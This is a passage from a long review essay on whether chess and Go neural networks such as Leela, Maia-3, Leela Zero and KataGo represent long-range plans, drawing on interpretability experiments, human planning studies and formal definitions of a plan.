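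BT4 therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction until the end. This matches what Cruz found for puzzles with two good lines. The network's design encourages this, as Lin and colleagues point out, because each move's score comes from the two squares it starts and ends on. But all three measures compare first moves, so they don't show whether a pathway includes the opponent's reply or the player's follow-up. The researchers give only one example, a position in which the pathway reproduces the look-ahead effect and fills in more of the steps.

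The main case study, in which BT4 ranks a pawn capture above a mate in one, counts against the idea that the network calculates. BT4 gives the mate, a queen capture on h7, a probability of only 28.8%, little more than the 26.1% it gives another queen move. A program that tried the mating move on an internal board would find that Black has no legal reply and would choose the move with near certainty. This one position shows that BT4 doesn't reliably test moves this way, even one ply deep, but it can't show how often BT4 makes such mistakes.

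The pathway contains information about separate conditions for the mate. Some units transmit information that White's bishop on d3 controls h7. Another marks the squares that Black's rook on f7 guards along its rank, which do not include h7. When the researchers copied that unit's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. BT4 thus uses the right facts but does not combine them into a firm conclusion.

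Lin and colleagues traced the error to White's pawn on g2, which has a larger effect. Removing the pawn raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and switching off the unit that registers it raises the probability to 90.6%. The researchers partly attribute this to the pawn's protection of the queen on h3, since losing that protection gives BT4 a reason to move the queen. They also think that removing the pawn changes where BT4 registers a threat from Black's rook. But when they tested these two links separately, the probabilities of the moves concerned changed by less than four percentage points each. Most of the rise of about 62 points remains unexplained.

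### How much of a future move can a probe guess?

Jenner and colleagues compared their probe with a random-weights baseline, which doesn't show how well one could guess the future move from the board and the first move alone. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that does, in its probing of a very different kind of chess player.

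One chess-playing network is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It receives a picture of the board and redraws it with its choice of best move marked, the start square in blue and the target square in red. It isn't given the rules and has to infer them from examples. After training on three million Lichess puzzles, it found the correct first move in 56% of new ones.

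For the probing experiment, the researchers used a weaker version trained on one million puzzles. They trained probes to identify the squares of the opponent's reply (the second ply) and the player's follow-up (the third). The scoring excluded squares that earlier plies had already used, since those might carry the coloured marks. Each probe ranks the squares and is scored by average precision, which is 100% if the right squares always come first.

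| Information given to the probe | Reply | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| The board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| The board and the correct first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Activations before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Activations after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

Training on chess added information about both future moves, and the gain of about six or seven points over the best baseline is well outside the margin of error. But a probe given only the board and the first move achieves most of the same score. These figures don't apply to Leela, because the puzzles, networks and scores all differ. Still, a similar baseline for Leela would probably be well above the 15% from random weights, especially since the replies in the filtered puzzles are so obvious.

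In the same study, the image model in its best setting found the first move in 90.4% of mates in one, 85.3% of mates in two, 69.6% of mates in three and 64.4% of longer mates. Accuracy fell as the mates got longer, which is the opposite of the trend in the composed problems. The network is different, but the puzzles come from real games, so the result supports the suspicion that the earlier trend was due more to how composers work than to depth.

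Razlighi and colleagues also measured how deep Stockfish had to search before it ranked the right move first. The image model's accuracy was 67.8% on puzzles that needed a depth of 1 and 48.0% on those that needed a depth of 2 to 3. It changed much less beyond that, and was still 39.3% on puzzles that needed a depth of 10 to 30. If the model calculated line by line, we would expect its accuracy to fall more steeply on the deepest puzzles.

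A video version of the model draws the moves that follow as well as the first one, including the opponent's replies, so the researchers could see the line it expected. When its first move was correct, the reply it drew was the opponent's best in 51.4% of puzzles, but when its first move was wrong, this fell to 28.6%. After a wrong first move, the drawn reply left the player's chance of winning 35.9 percentage points higher, on average, than the best reply would have. The researchers call this "wishful thinking". A player who calculates uses the opponent's best reply to reject a bad move, but the line this model draws tends to make the bad move appear to work. A network can therefore represent a whole line of future moves without using it to check the first one.

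### Does a stronger player use more of the network?

If skill at chess came from calculating further ahead, a stronger network might need to use more of its layers in sequence to choose a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players. Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner rated 700 or a strong player rated 2500.

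Maia-3 has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman ablated every head in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the raw score of one particular move. The average depth of the computation is then

C = Σ ℓ·m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ),

where ℓ is the number of a layer and m(ℓ) is the total size of the changes from its heads. The first tests used forks that attack the king and queen together. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, C increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at every one of the 18 steps in between.

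Litman notes a parallel with research on people, whose planning depth grows with expertise. But the results for different kinds of puzzle give little reason to think that deeper layers correspond to more distant moves. For each kind, Litman measured how much further C shifted for the solution than for the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, differences that are within the margin of error. It was also 0.10 for long solutions without a mate. The largest extra shift, 0.51, was for the knight fork, which wins the queen on the player's next move.

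The shift also occurs for quiet moves and even for blunders, to which Maia-3 assigns lower probability as the rating rises. Litman tentatively attributes the shift to more specialised heads that come into use at higher ratings. One early head contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and together they account for 30% of the total effect at 2500. One of them attends along knight moves and often links a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it and another piece. This is more detailed knowledge of how forks work, and it does not require looking further ahead. The published figures come from a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, but Litman reports that first results from a smaller and a larger version show the same trend.

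## What do Go networks show about long sequences of moves?

The chess experiments reach at most seven plies ahead. In Go, a common forced sequence called the ladder can last about 60 moves. Each Go move is one stone placed by one player, so it counts as one ply. Ladders are an obvious place to look for evidence that a network takes account of distant events, but that alone would not show planning.

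### The ladder

Stones in Go never move, but a player can capture them. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on their next move.

A ladder begins when the attacker puts a stone in atari and the defender runs by adding another stone next to it. The group now has two liberties, but the attacker fills one, putting it in atari again. The defender has to run in the only direction left. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group.

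The defender escapes if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, because they can connect to it and gain liberties when the chase reaches it. Before starting a ladder, the attacker therefore needs to know whether a stone on the far side of the board is in the way. A ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves to read out, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a set of tests by xela on a Go forum. People learn early on to read ladders by following the diagonal with their eyes, but this has been hard for programs. Many of them, from the original AlphaGo to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, use a separate piece of code for ladders.

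### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studies Leela Zero's network without search. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and its largest network has 40 layers and 47 million parameters. Du chose it over KataGo because KataGo's input already marks the moves that catch stones in a ladder, while Leela Zero receives only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is.

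Leela Zero is a convolutional network, a type developed for recognising images. Each layer holds 256 maps of the board, called channels, with one number for every point. The network computes each number from nearby points in the previous layer, so information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction.

Du first looked at how the network's choice of move develops across its layers, using a method similar to the "logit lens" for language models. The method feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the final step of the policy network. In Du's examples, the best moves already stood out at layer 10, but the full probability distribution did not come close to the final one until after layer 30.

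The method can work only if early and late layers store information in much the same format, which they mostly do in Leela Zero. Information about a point tends to stay at that point, and many channels keep their role as successive layers refine their contents. For example, some channels record where each player's stones are, and channel 166 holds something close to a map of good moves. Du could observe this arrangement directly, whereas Jenner and colleagues had to guess that the chess network keeps information about a move on the squares involved.

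For the ladder test, Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether there was a breaker. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (both are averages of logarithms converted back). Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. The size of the effect is

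(log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker)),

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network behaved as if the breaker were there.

Much of the network contributed a little, but channel 118 contributed far more. Patching it in the first five layers replaces 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 layers pass on. This had an effect of 79.9%, which on the average figures would lower the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

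Channel 118 seems to register whether something stands in the way along one diagonal. It does not detect ladders as such. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the move probabilities changed completely but the channel hardly changed. Other parts of the network must determine whether an obstruction on the diagonal matters. Ladders running in the other three directions appear to have similar channels. Du could only partly explain how channel 118 gets its information. 154 combinations of layer and channel feed into it, and together they account for about 40% of its effect.

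Du wanted to learn whether Leela Zero searches internally, and concluded that it reads ladders with simple heuristics. The main evidence is how early the network forms its judgement. In Du's example, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and the judgement has formed by then. A ladder takes about four plies to advance one point diagonally, so a chase across the seven or eight points that information can cover in four layers would take about 30 plies. The first five layers contain only ten convolutions, too few to play out the chase one ply at a time.

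Du also found a few channels whose activations looked as if the network were playing out the ladder, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the judgement. Someone who had only looked at pictures of the activations could easily have reported that the network was searching internally.

The study covers the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone in the path, and examines one diagonal direction in detail. Du also had to restrict the boards to ladders of two starting lengths, because Leela Zero evaluates ladders much less accurately when more or fewer of their moves are already on the board. Du attributes this to training, because strong players rarely play ladders out and so long ones almost never appear in the training games. A general procedure for following the chase should depend less on how far it has already gone.

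### Reading the ladder out or judging it at a glance

Leela Zero's developers released many networks during training, so small and large ones could be compared. xela gave seven of them two positions in which White could start a ladder. The ladder worked in one position, and in the other Black had a ladder breaker in the opposite corner. This time xela ran the search, with 2,000 playouts per position (a playout is one path through the search tree). The percentages below are the policy's probabilities for starting the ladder, before any search.

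| Layers | Ladder works | Ladder is broken | Choice after search when the ladder is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (earlier) | 28% | 29% | Another move (right) |
| 5 (later) | 54% | 57% | Another move (right) |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | Another move (right) |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | Ladder (wrong) |
| 15 | 88% | 93% | Ladder (wrong) |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | Ladder (wrong) |
| 40 | 97% | 3% | Another move (right) |

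Only the largest network's policy distinguished between the two positions. The later five-layer network needed just over 500 playouts to detect that the ladder failed. The ten-layer network's search followed the chase partway, but the value network still estimated White's chance of winning at 79%, and the search turned to other moves. The 40-layer network's search hardly explored the ladder.

Two positions are little evidence, and another player on the forum suspected that the largest network might just have learned that a stone in that corner is bad for this ladder. A third player found a position where a slightly later network went wrong. Black had played a ladder breaker and could now escape, but the search tried the escape in only three of 1.3 million playouts. Once the player put the escaping move on the board, White's predicted chances fell. Judging ladders without playing them out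 saves a lot of search, but a mistake in the policy can also keep the search from trying the right move.

The type of network matters too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a ten-layer convolutional network with one that had three transformer layers among its ten. Transformer layers can link any two points on the board directly. The researchers trained both networks on a million human games, froze them, and trained a probe on each to predict whether the defender in a ladder escapes. Accuracy on new positions was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one. Half the ladders were successes and half were failures, but the researchers counted every uncertain answer as wrong, so 59.15% is better relative to chance than it looks.

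In one ladder position, an attention head in the mixed network linked the first escaping move to the stones in danger and to the distant stone they would reach at the end of the chase. Leela has similar links between present and future moves, but here the distant stone is already on the board. The evidence is also a single picture, and Ju and colleagues did not report removing the link to see whether the network used it.

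A full ladder is about four times as long as the minority attack, but it is still tactics, because each atari leaves the defender one way to run and the attacker must then give atari again from the correct side. Because the moves are forced, a network can also judge the ladder without playing it out. In the simplest case, the result depends only on whether there is a stone on the diagonal. A network could therefore take account of an event 60 plies away without having a plan.

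### Does predicting several moves amount to planning?

Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, tried to train a network to think further ahead. Most Go networks of the time learned to predict the next move in human games. Their 12-layer network learned to predict the next k moves by both players from the current board. They wanted it to focus on "a strategic plan" and not just the immediate move. They also expected the extra predictions to give the network more to learn from.

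Each of the k moves has its own output. In its simplest form, training of this kind minimises

−Σ log pᵢ(mᵢ | s), for i from 1 to k,

where s is the present position, mᵢ is the i-th move that the players actually made, and pᵢ is the probability that the i-th output gave it. With k = 3, the network predicts the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up, which is also the distance in Jenner and colleagues' main experiments.

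The network's accuracy at predicting the next move was only slightly higher than that of earlier networks, at 57% compared with about 55%. Training it to predict more moves had a larger effect on playing strength. Networks trained to predict two or three moves had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher against Pachi, a tree-search program, than a network trained to predict one. Predicting more than three moves brought diminishing returns. The gap between Tian and Zhu's released bots is even larger, with the one-move version winning 71.5% of its games against Pachi and the three-move version winning 88.7%. But the three-move bot also had more input features and learned from professional rather than amateur games, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of predicting more moves.

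The additional training signal could explain the improvement just as well as learned planning could. Tian and Zhu found that the signal in the upper layers was up to 2.4 times as strong with three predictions as with one. KataGo also has an output for the opponent's next move, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it is there only to speed up training, and the program ignores it when choosing a move.

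The design is also poorly suited to representing plans. The output for the third move depends on the current board but not on which moves the other two outputs favour. If the opponent has two good replies that call for different follow-ups, the third output can only spread its probability over both follow-ups, without showing which goes with which reply. A player with a plan may also know what to aim for without knowing the next three moves. In the minority attack, White may know that the aim is to give Black a weak pawn on c6 but be undecided between a4 and Rab1. A network trained to predict exact moves would lose accuracy if it got their order wrong, even if it represented the right aim.

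Tian and Zhu judged their bots to be better at strategy than at tactics. The bots played well across the whole board and made good shapes, but sometimes lost groups in simple local fights. They also occasionally lost a ladder, a long forced sequence that beginners can read, so Tian and Zhu added a small search module to handle ladders. A network's ability at long forced lines is therefore a poor guide to its ability at strategy.

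### Players' terms in the activations

If Go networks have strategic knowledge, some of it might correspond to the words that players use. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, tested this with 9,524 full-size games and the 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers had written on them. They studied two networks, one that had learned to imitate recorded games and ELF OpenGo, which learned by playing against itself. They trained probes to predict from each network's activations whether the comment on a position would mention each of the 30 most frequent Go terms.

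The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. These are ten of the terms, divided here by how much of the board they usually concern:

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local** | | | |
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
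| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space that a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| **Whole board** | | | |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Moyo | Large sphere of influence | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Tenuki | Playing elsewhere instead of answering | 0.66 | 0.68 |
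| Territory | Empty space that a player controls | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The whole-board terms were about as easy to predict as the local ones. The probes generally predicted these terms best from the later layers, whereas simple patterns that a program can find by fixed rules, such as eyes and walls, were easiest to read in the early layers. Ladders were the hardest of these patterns to read in both networks.

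There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. A probe could probably recognise the opening from the small number of stones, without any strategic knowledge. Tomlin and colleagues included the ordinary word "opponents" as a control, and it scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, presumably because reviewers use it in particular kinds of position. Reviewers also don't mention obvious things, which lowers the scores for common terms such as atari. The study did not test whether the networks use any of this information.

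Even a perfect probe score for "moyo" would show only that the network registers a large area of influence. The owner might turn that area into territory or use it to attack, and the opponent might invade it. Tomlin and colleagues' probes can't distinguish between these plans.

### Large encircled groups

Whole-board judgements in Go networks can also fail badly. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings stronger than any human player, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. KataGo often predicted victory with over 99% confidence until one move before it lost the ring, although people can see the danger well in advance. When the researchers compared two positions that differed only by the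 stone that closed the ring, a few channels at layer 26 reacted strongly, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Training KataGo on such positions changed the same channels. Ju and colleagues found that their mixed network lost to the attack in 23.9% of games that began with a ring already in place, compared with 70.4% for the purely convolutional one. These results suggest that a convolutional network evaluates a large group by passing local information from point to point, which usually works but can fail when the group forms a ring. A confident forecast for the whole board may therefore combine many local judgements without recognising the opponent's overall plan.

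### Is there a Go version of the look-ahead experiments?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a Go version of the chess look-ahead experiments. Recent Go research uses programs in other ways instead. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) has language models explain a move in words by looking for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the "strategic tension" of positions. Both could help researchers find positions worth studying, but neither method requires access to a network's activations.

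Du's study comes closest to the chess experiments, but it patched information about a stone already on the board, while they patched empty squares where a piece would land later. The chess test looks feasible in Go, since Leela Zero also keeps most information about a point at that point. Researchers could patch the empty point where a player's next stone should go, in fights whose outcome does not depend on a single stone along a diagonal.

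## What would count as a long-range plan?

Under the working definition, a plan is a goal several moves away that guides how moves are chosen and organised but leaves their exact order open. This includes the minority attack and excludes ladders, but it doesn't specify what an experimenter should look for inside a network. Studies of human players are a useful starting point because people can at least say what they are trying to do.

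### How people plan at the board

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) describes experiments he ran between 1938 and 1943. He gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud until they chose a move. The players ranged from amateurs to grandmasters and included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

De Groot sorted the players' aims by how specific they were. The most general was to see which moves deserved attention. Then came a direction without a first move, then a particular move, and finally the lines that followed from it. Players often had a direction before they had a move. One master decided "I must do something on the King's wing" and then looked for a way to do it. Another wanted to avoid exchanging a knight, so he looked for either a good square for it or a threat that would let it stay where it was. In one test position,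 nearly every player weighed the same two plans, opening up the enemy king's position and holding the opponent back.

The Chess.com blog post *How to think in chess?* makes the same point with the example of a player who prefers a minority attack to consolidating the centre but has not yet chosen a next move. But much of the thinking in de Groot's records is concrete. On average, the players set out to examine a particular move four or five times per session, more often than they named a direction.

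The masters differed from weaker players mainly in which moves they chose to examine. They did not calculate further ahead, although De Groot had expected them to. In a second experiment, he showed one player from each of four classes a series of positions for a few seconds each. The grandmaster and the master both scored 93% at reconstructing the positions, while a strong amateur scored 68% and a weaker one 51%. When players put a piece on the wrong square, it was often a square that would have been good for that piece to reach. The master also reported that some empty squares stood out, such as one where a player could establish a piece in a single move. This is loosely similar to the empty target squares that matter inside Leela, though it rests on one player's description of his own perception.

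These records show how a player forms a plan but not whether he keeps to it, because each session ended with the choice of one move. De Groot also warns that a player who mentions no direction may still have one in mind, so the records may omit some plans.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that better players look further ahead, though in a simpler game than chess or Go. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising line further. It also leaves out features at random to mimic inattention. Planning depth is the length of the principal variation that the fitted model finds.

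Over five sessions, 30 participants planned about a quarter of a ply deeper each session, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app. But in another experiment, participants who had more time per move planned deeper without playing any better. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in a long dispute about whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search. The two may work together. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise the important features faster and so have time to evaluate more positions.

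The estimated depth was usually between four and six moves. The principal variation includes the opponent's moves, so this is only two or three of the player's own, about as far as the look-ahead found in Leela. The later moves are less definite than the first few because the model adds random error at every step.

Planning depth is the length of the line a player considers. De Groot's players planned in a different sense, by deciding what to achieve before deciding how. A player could calculate only three plies ahead at every turn and still carry out a minority attack that takes 20 plies.

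### Plans as partial and persistent commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of this second kind of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He describes a plan as a commitment that settles some questions and leaves others open. Someone who plans to visit Paris in May has decided where and when to go but may not yet have chosen a train. The plan guides later thinking, because the traveller now has to work out how to get there and rule out anything incompatible, such as a meeting in London on the same day. The plan is also stable, in that the traveller does not reconsider it every morning but will if the hotel burns down. Bratman argues that people need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later.

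The minority attack clearly has the same features. White has decided to play on the queenside but not whether to play a4 or Rab1 first. Each turn, White looks for a safe way to get the b-pawn to b5, and reconsiders which wing to play on only if Black does something that affects that choice.

Bratman also separates intending from wanting. White may want both a weak black pawn on c6 and an attack on the king, and a program could give both a high value. But White usually doesn't have time to pursue both, and having a plan means having chosen one. So evidence that a network values an outcome isn't enough to show that it's pursuing that outcome.

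Computer scientists have used this model to build programs called belief-desire-intention agents, which keep separate records of what they take to be true, what they want and what they have committed to. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) warns that these terms mean much less in such programs than they do in everyday talk about people. An entry in a list called "intentions" is a commitment only if the rest of the program treats it as one.

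### Chess programs that contained plans

Some chess programs of the 1970s had explicit plans in their code. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, list several from a period when programmers tried to guide play with hand-written patterns. Jacques Pitrat's program, described in *A Chess Combination Program Which Uses Plans* (1977), analysed a position to find plans and then considered mainly the moves that served them.

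David Wilkins went further with PARADISE, which he described in *Using Patterns and Plans in Chess* (1980). The program used hand-written rules to recognise patterns on the board, such as a piece with no escape, and built plans from them. A plan was a branching list of instructions. Each instruction might be an exact move or a smaller goal, such as getting a rook safely to a certain square, and what came next could depend on the opponent's reply. The plan then guided the search for several plies, so the program didn't need to fully analyse every new position. PARADISE found winning lines as long as 19 plies while examining only tens or hundreds of positions.

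A programmer can check whether PARADISE has a plan by printing the list. The list leaves some details open, directs the search and changes with the opponent's replies. But both programs looked for combinations, which are tactics. An explicit goal that organises moves can therefore serve a short forced win just as well as a slow strategic attack, and finding such a goal inside a network would not show which of the two the network was computing.

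Krishnan and Martens' own rules are simpler. Each rule describes a type of position and suggests a move in it, such as one that forks the king and another piece. Nothing in the rule covers what should happen afterwards, so it is a habit rather than a plan. When Krishnan and Martens tested seven of the rules on 325,830 positions, the suggested moves were further from Stockfish's choices, by their measure, than random moves were.

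### A long line or a lasting preference

Nobody can print a list of plans from Leela, so a definition has to refer to something that researchers can measure. The simplest candidate is a long predicted sequence of moves. In symbols, a network in position s has a plan if a probe can read

(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

from its activations, where mᵢ is the i-th move to come and n is large. This definition fits the existing experiments well, since Jenner and colleagues' probe reads m₃, and it does capture foresight. But the ladder would count as a plan, while many minority attacks would not.

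Evans's minority attack shows why. He played Rab1, b4, a4, Rfc1, b5, axb5 and bxc6. Some of these moves have to come before others (the b-pawn must pass b4 to reach b5, for example), but the two rook moves could come at almost any point. If we ignore Black's replies, these constraints alone allow 126 orders, with four possible first moves. A player with this plan but no preference about the order would give each sequence a probability of less than 1%, so a probe for exact sequences would find almost nothing.

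Another candidate is a lasting preference. Many programs evaluate a position with a weighted sum,

V(s) = Σ wᵢcᵢ(s),

where each cᵢ(s) is a static concept, such as the number of weak black pawns, and wᵢ is the weight the program gives it. The model of van Opheusden and colleagues scores positions in this way. One could then say that a program plans to weaken Black's pawns if it gives weak black pawns a large weight. This definition captures the aim and leaves the order of moves open.

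A program can exploit weaknesses opportunistically without having a long-range plan. Suppose it looks one ply ahead and gives a large weight to weak black pawns. It will damage Black's pawns whenever a single move can do so, but the weight won't lead it to prepare the damage. Evans's Rab1 and a4 left Black's pawns as they were, so the weight alone would not have favoured these moves over any other quiet move.

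A network could get around this by learning to rate each step highly in itself, such as a rook behind the b-pawn, then a pawn on b4, then a pawn on b5. It could then play the whole minority attack without representing the weak pawn on c6 at any point before the exchange. Nobody could tell its moves from Evans's by reading the game record.

### Options

Research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has a formal way to describe behaviour that lasts several steps. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999) and called such a course of action an option. An option has three parts,

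(I, π, β).

I is the set of positions in which the option can start. π(a | s) is the probability of playing move a in position s while the option is running, and β(s) is the probability that the option ends when the game reaches s.

For the minority attack, the initiation set (I) would contain positions with the right pawn structure. The policy π would favour moves such as b4, a4 and Rab1, with probabilities that depend on the position. The termination probability β would be 1 once Black has a weak pawn on c6 or d5, or once the attack can no longer create one, and 0 otherwise. Because π can favour different moves once a black pawn stands on b5, this definition also covers Donner's change of course against Hort after Black blocked the b-pawn.

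An option thus covers a long period, leaves the order of moves open and includes a rule for stopping. A program that chooses between options also has to keep track of which one it's carrying out, and that record represents its commitment to a plan. If a position allows both a minority attack and an attack on the king, a program without this record could switch between them from turn to turn and complete neither.

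But almost any behaviour fits the definition. A ladder is an option that starts when a stone is in atari and ends when the group escapes or is captured. "Play Leela's most probable move until the game ends" is also an option, and so is any single move. None of the three parts has to represent a goal, since π could be a table of positions and moves. The definition describes only plan-like behaviour, so a researcher could fit an option to a network's games without learning anything about what happens inside the network.

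### A future goal that selects the present move

To rule out the table, a definition can require that the network represents the goal and uses it. Let G be a feature of the activations in position s that encodes a property of later positions, such as "Black has a weak pawn on c6". The network uses the goal if changing G changes the choice of move. In the notation of causal inference,

P(a | s, do(G = g)) ≠ P(a | s, do(G = g′)),

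where a is a move and "do" means that the researcher sets G directly and leaves the board as it is. The change should also make sense. If g′ stands for an attack on Black's king, for example, the network should now favour moves that help such an attack.

This definition is closer to what people mean by acting for a purpose, and it rules out the network that rates each step highly only on its own merits. However, a plan as short as a mate in two could still meet it. In Jenner and colleagues' example, Leela plays the knight to g6 partly because of information about the later rook move to h4. The evidence covers only half of the definition, because the researchers managed to damage this information but not to insert a different future move.

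Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a stricter test of the same kind for language models, which write text one token at a time. They look inside the model for simple units, much like those that Lin and colleagues used to study BT4. A unit counts as evidence of planning for a later token, the goal, if it meets two conditions. First, the unit must promote the goal token, meaning that the token is among the top few when the researchers translate the unit's output directly into words. Second, when they suppress the unit at an early point and let the model continue, the next token must change, at least one token between that one and the goal must change, and the goal token must disappear. If the unit promotes a later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears, they call it improvisation.

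Nainani and colleagues developed the test from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" units, the new line ended in "habit". Nainani and colleagues gave the same task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which also produced a rhyme with "habit". But no unit in Gemma met both conditions, and the units for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

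On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which requires the number 1 near the end of the line. A unit that promotes "1" was active eight tokens before the number appeared, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the unit made Gemma close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

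The test is more demanding than the chess experiments, which measured only how the probability of the first move changed. In a chess version, the researcher would have to suppress the goal, play on against an opponent and see whether later moves changed too. The test has two weaknesses that would matter for strategic plans. First, changing the next token may change the rest as a side effect (no "1" can appear after Gemma has closed the bracket), so the goal's disappearance adds less evidence than it seems to. Second, the test can miss a plan when there are other reasons for the next step. White might play b4 to gain space as well as to prepare b5, and suppressing the goal of playing b5 would then leave the move unchanged.

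The goal in this test is also one exact token, which in chess would correspond to one exact move. But White's goal in the minority attack is a kind of position, which many different moves can produce. Nainani and colleagues say their definitions are not exhaustive, so a test for chess could replace the token with a property of the board.

### A path through strategic concepts

Banaee and Lowry define strategies over the course of a game. They describe each position by seven numbers, for material, mobility, vulnerability, control of the centre, coordination, pressure and space. A position is then a point v in a seven-dimensional space, and a game is a path v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. A strategy, such as an attack on the king, is a region R of that space. Their program recognises the strategy when

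vₜ ∈ R for several consecutive moves,

and the path is also heading towards the centre of R. Each player has a separate path, because the same position looks different from the two sides.

This definition suits strategy, which develops gradually. Two players can reach the same region by different moves in a different order, and a single threat that disappears on the next move doesn't count. Banaee and Lowry tried it on two games with expert commentary. In Tal–Hecht (1962), White's path stayed in the king-attack region for three moves after move 15, when the commentators also saw an assault on the king. In Petrosian–Pachman (1961), it stayed in the positional-sacrifice region for two moves after move 13.

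Two games are too few to show how often the program would report a strategy where there is none. Banaee and Lowry also set the boundaries of the regions by hand, and these don't seem fully settled, since the paper associates a king attack with low vulnerability in one place and high in another. None of the seven numbers specifically measures pawn structure, so the program would probably need another dimension to detect a minority attack.

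The main counterexample is an accidental attack. If Black repeatedly weakens the position around the black king while White brings out pieces to natural squares, the path may move steadily into the king-attack region even though White never aimed for it. Banaee and Lowry's method can also miss a plan, because a player may pursue one for 20 plies without getting near the region if the opponent defends well. The method describes the course of the game and uses nothing from inside a network, but it could help a researcher choose the stretches of a game where a network's activations are worth examining.

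### Does a plan have to be represented?

All these definitions raise an old and disputed philosophical question, which is whether a system can have a goal that nothing inside it represents. The best-known example is a chess program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes it from a 1977 review by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer had told Dennett that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit arose from the way the program's parts worked together.

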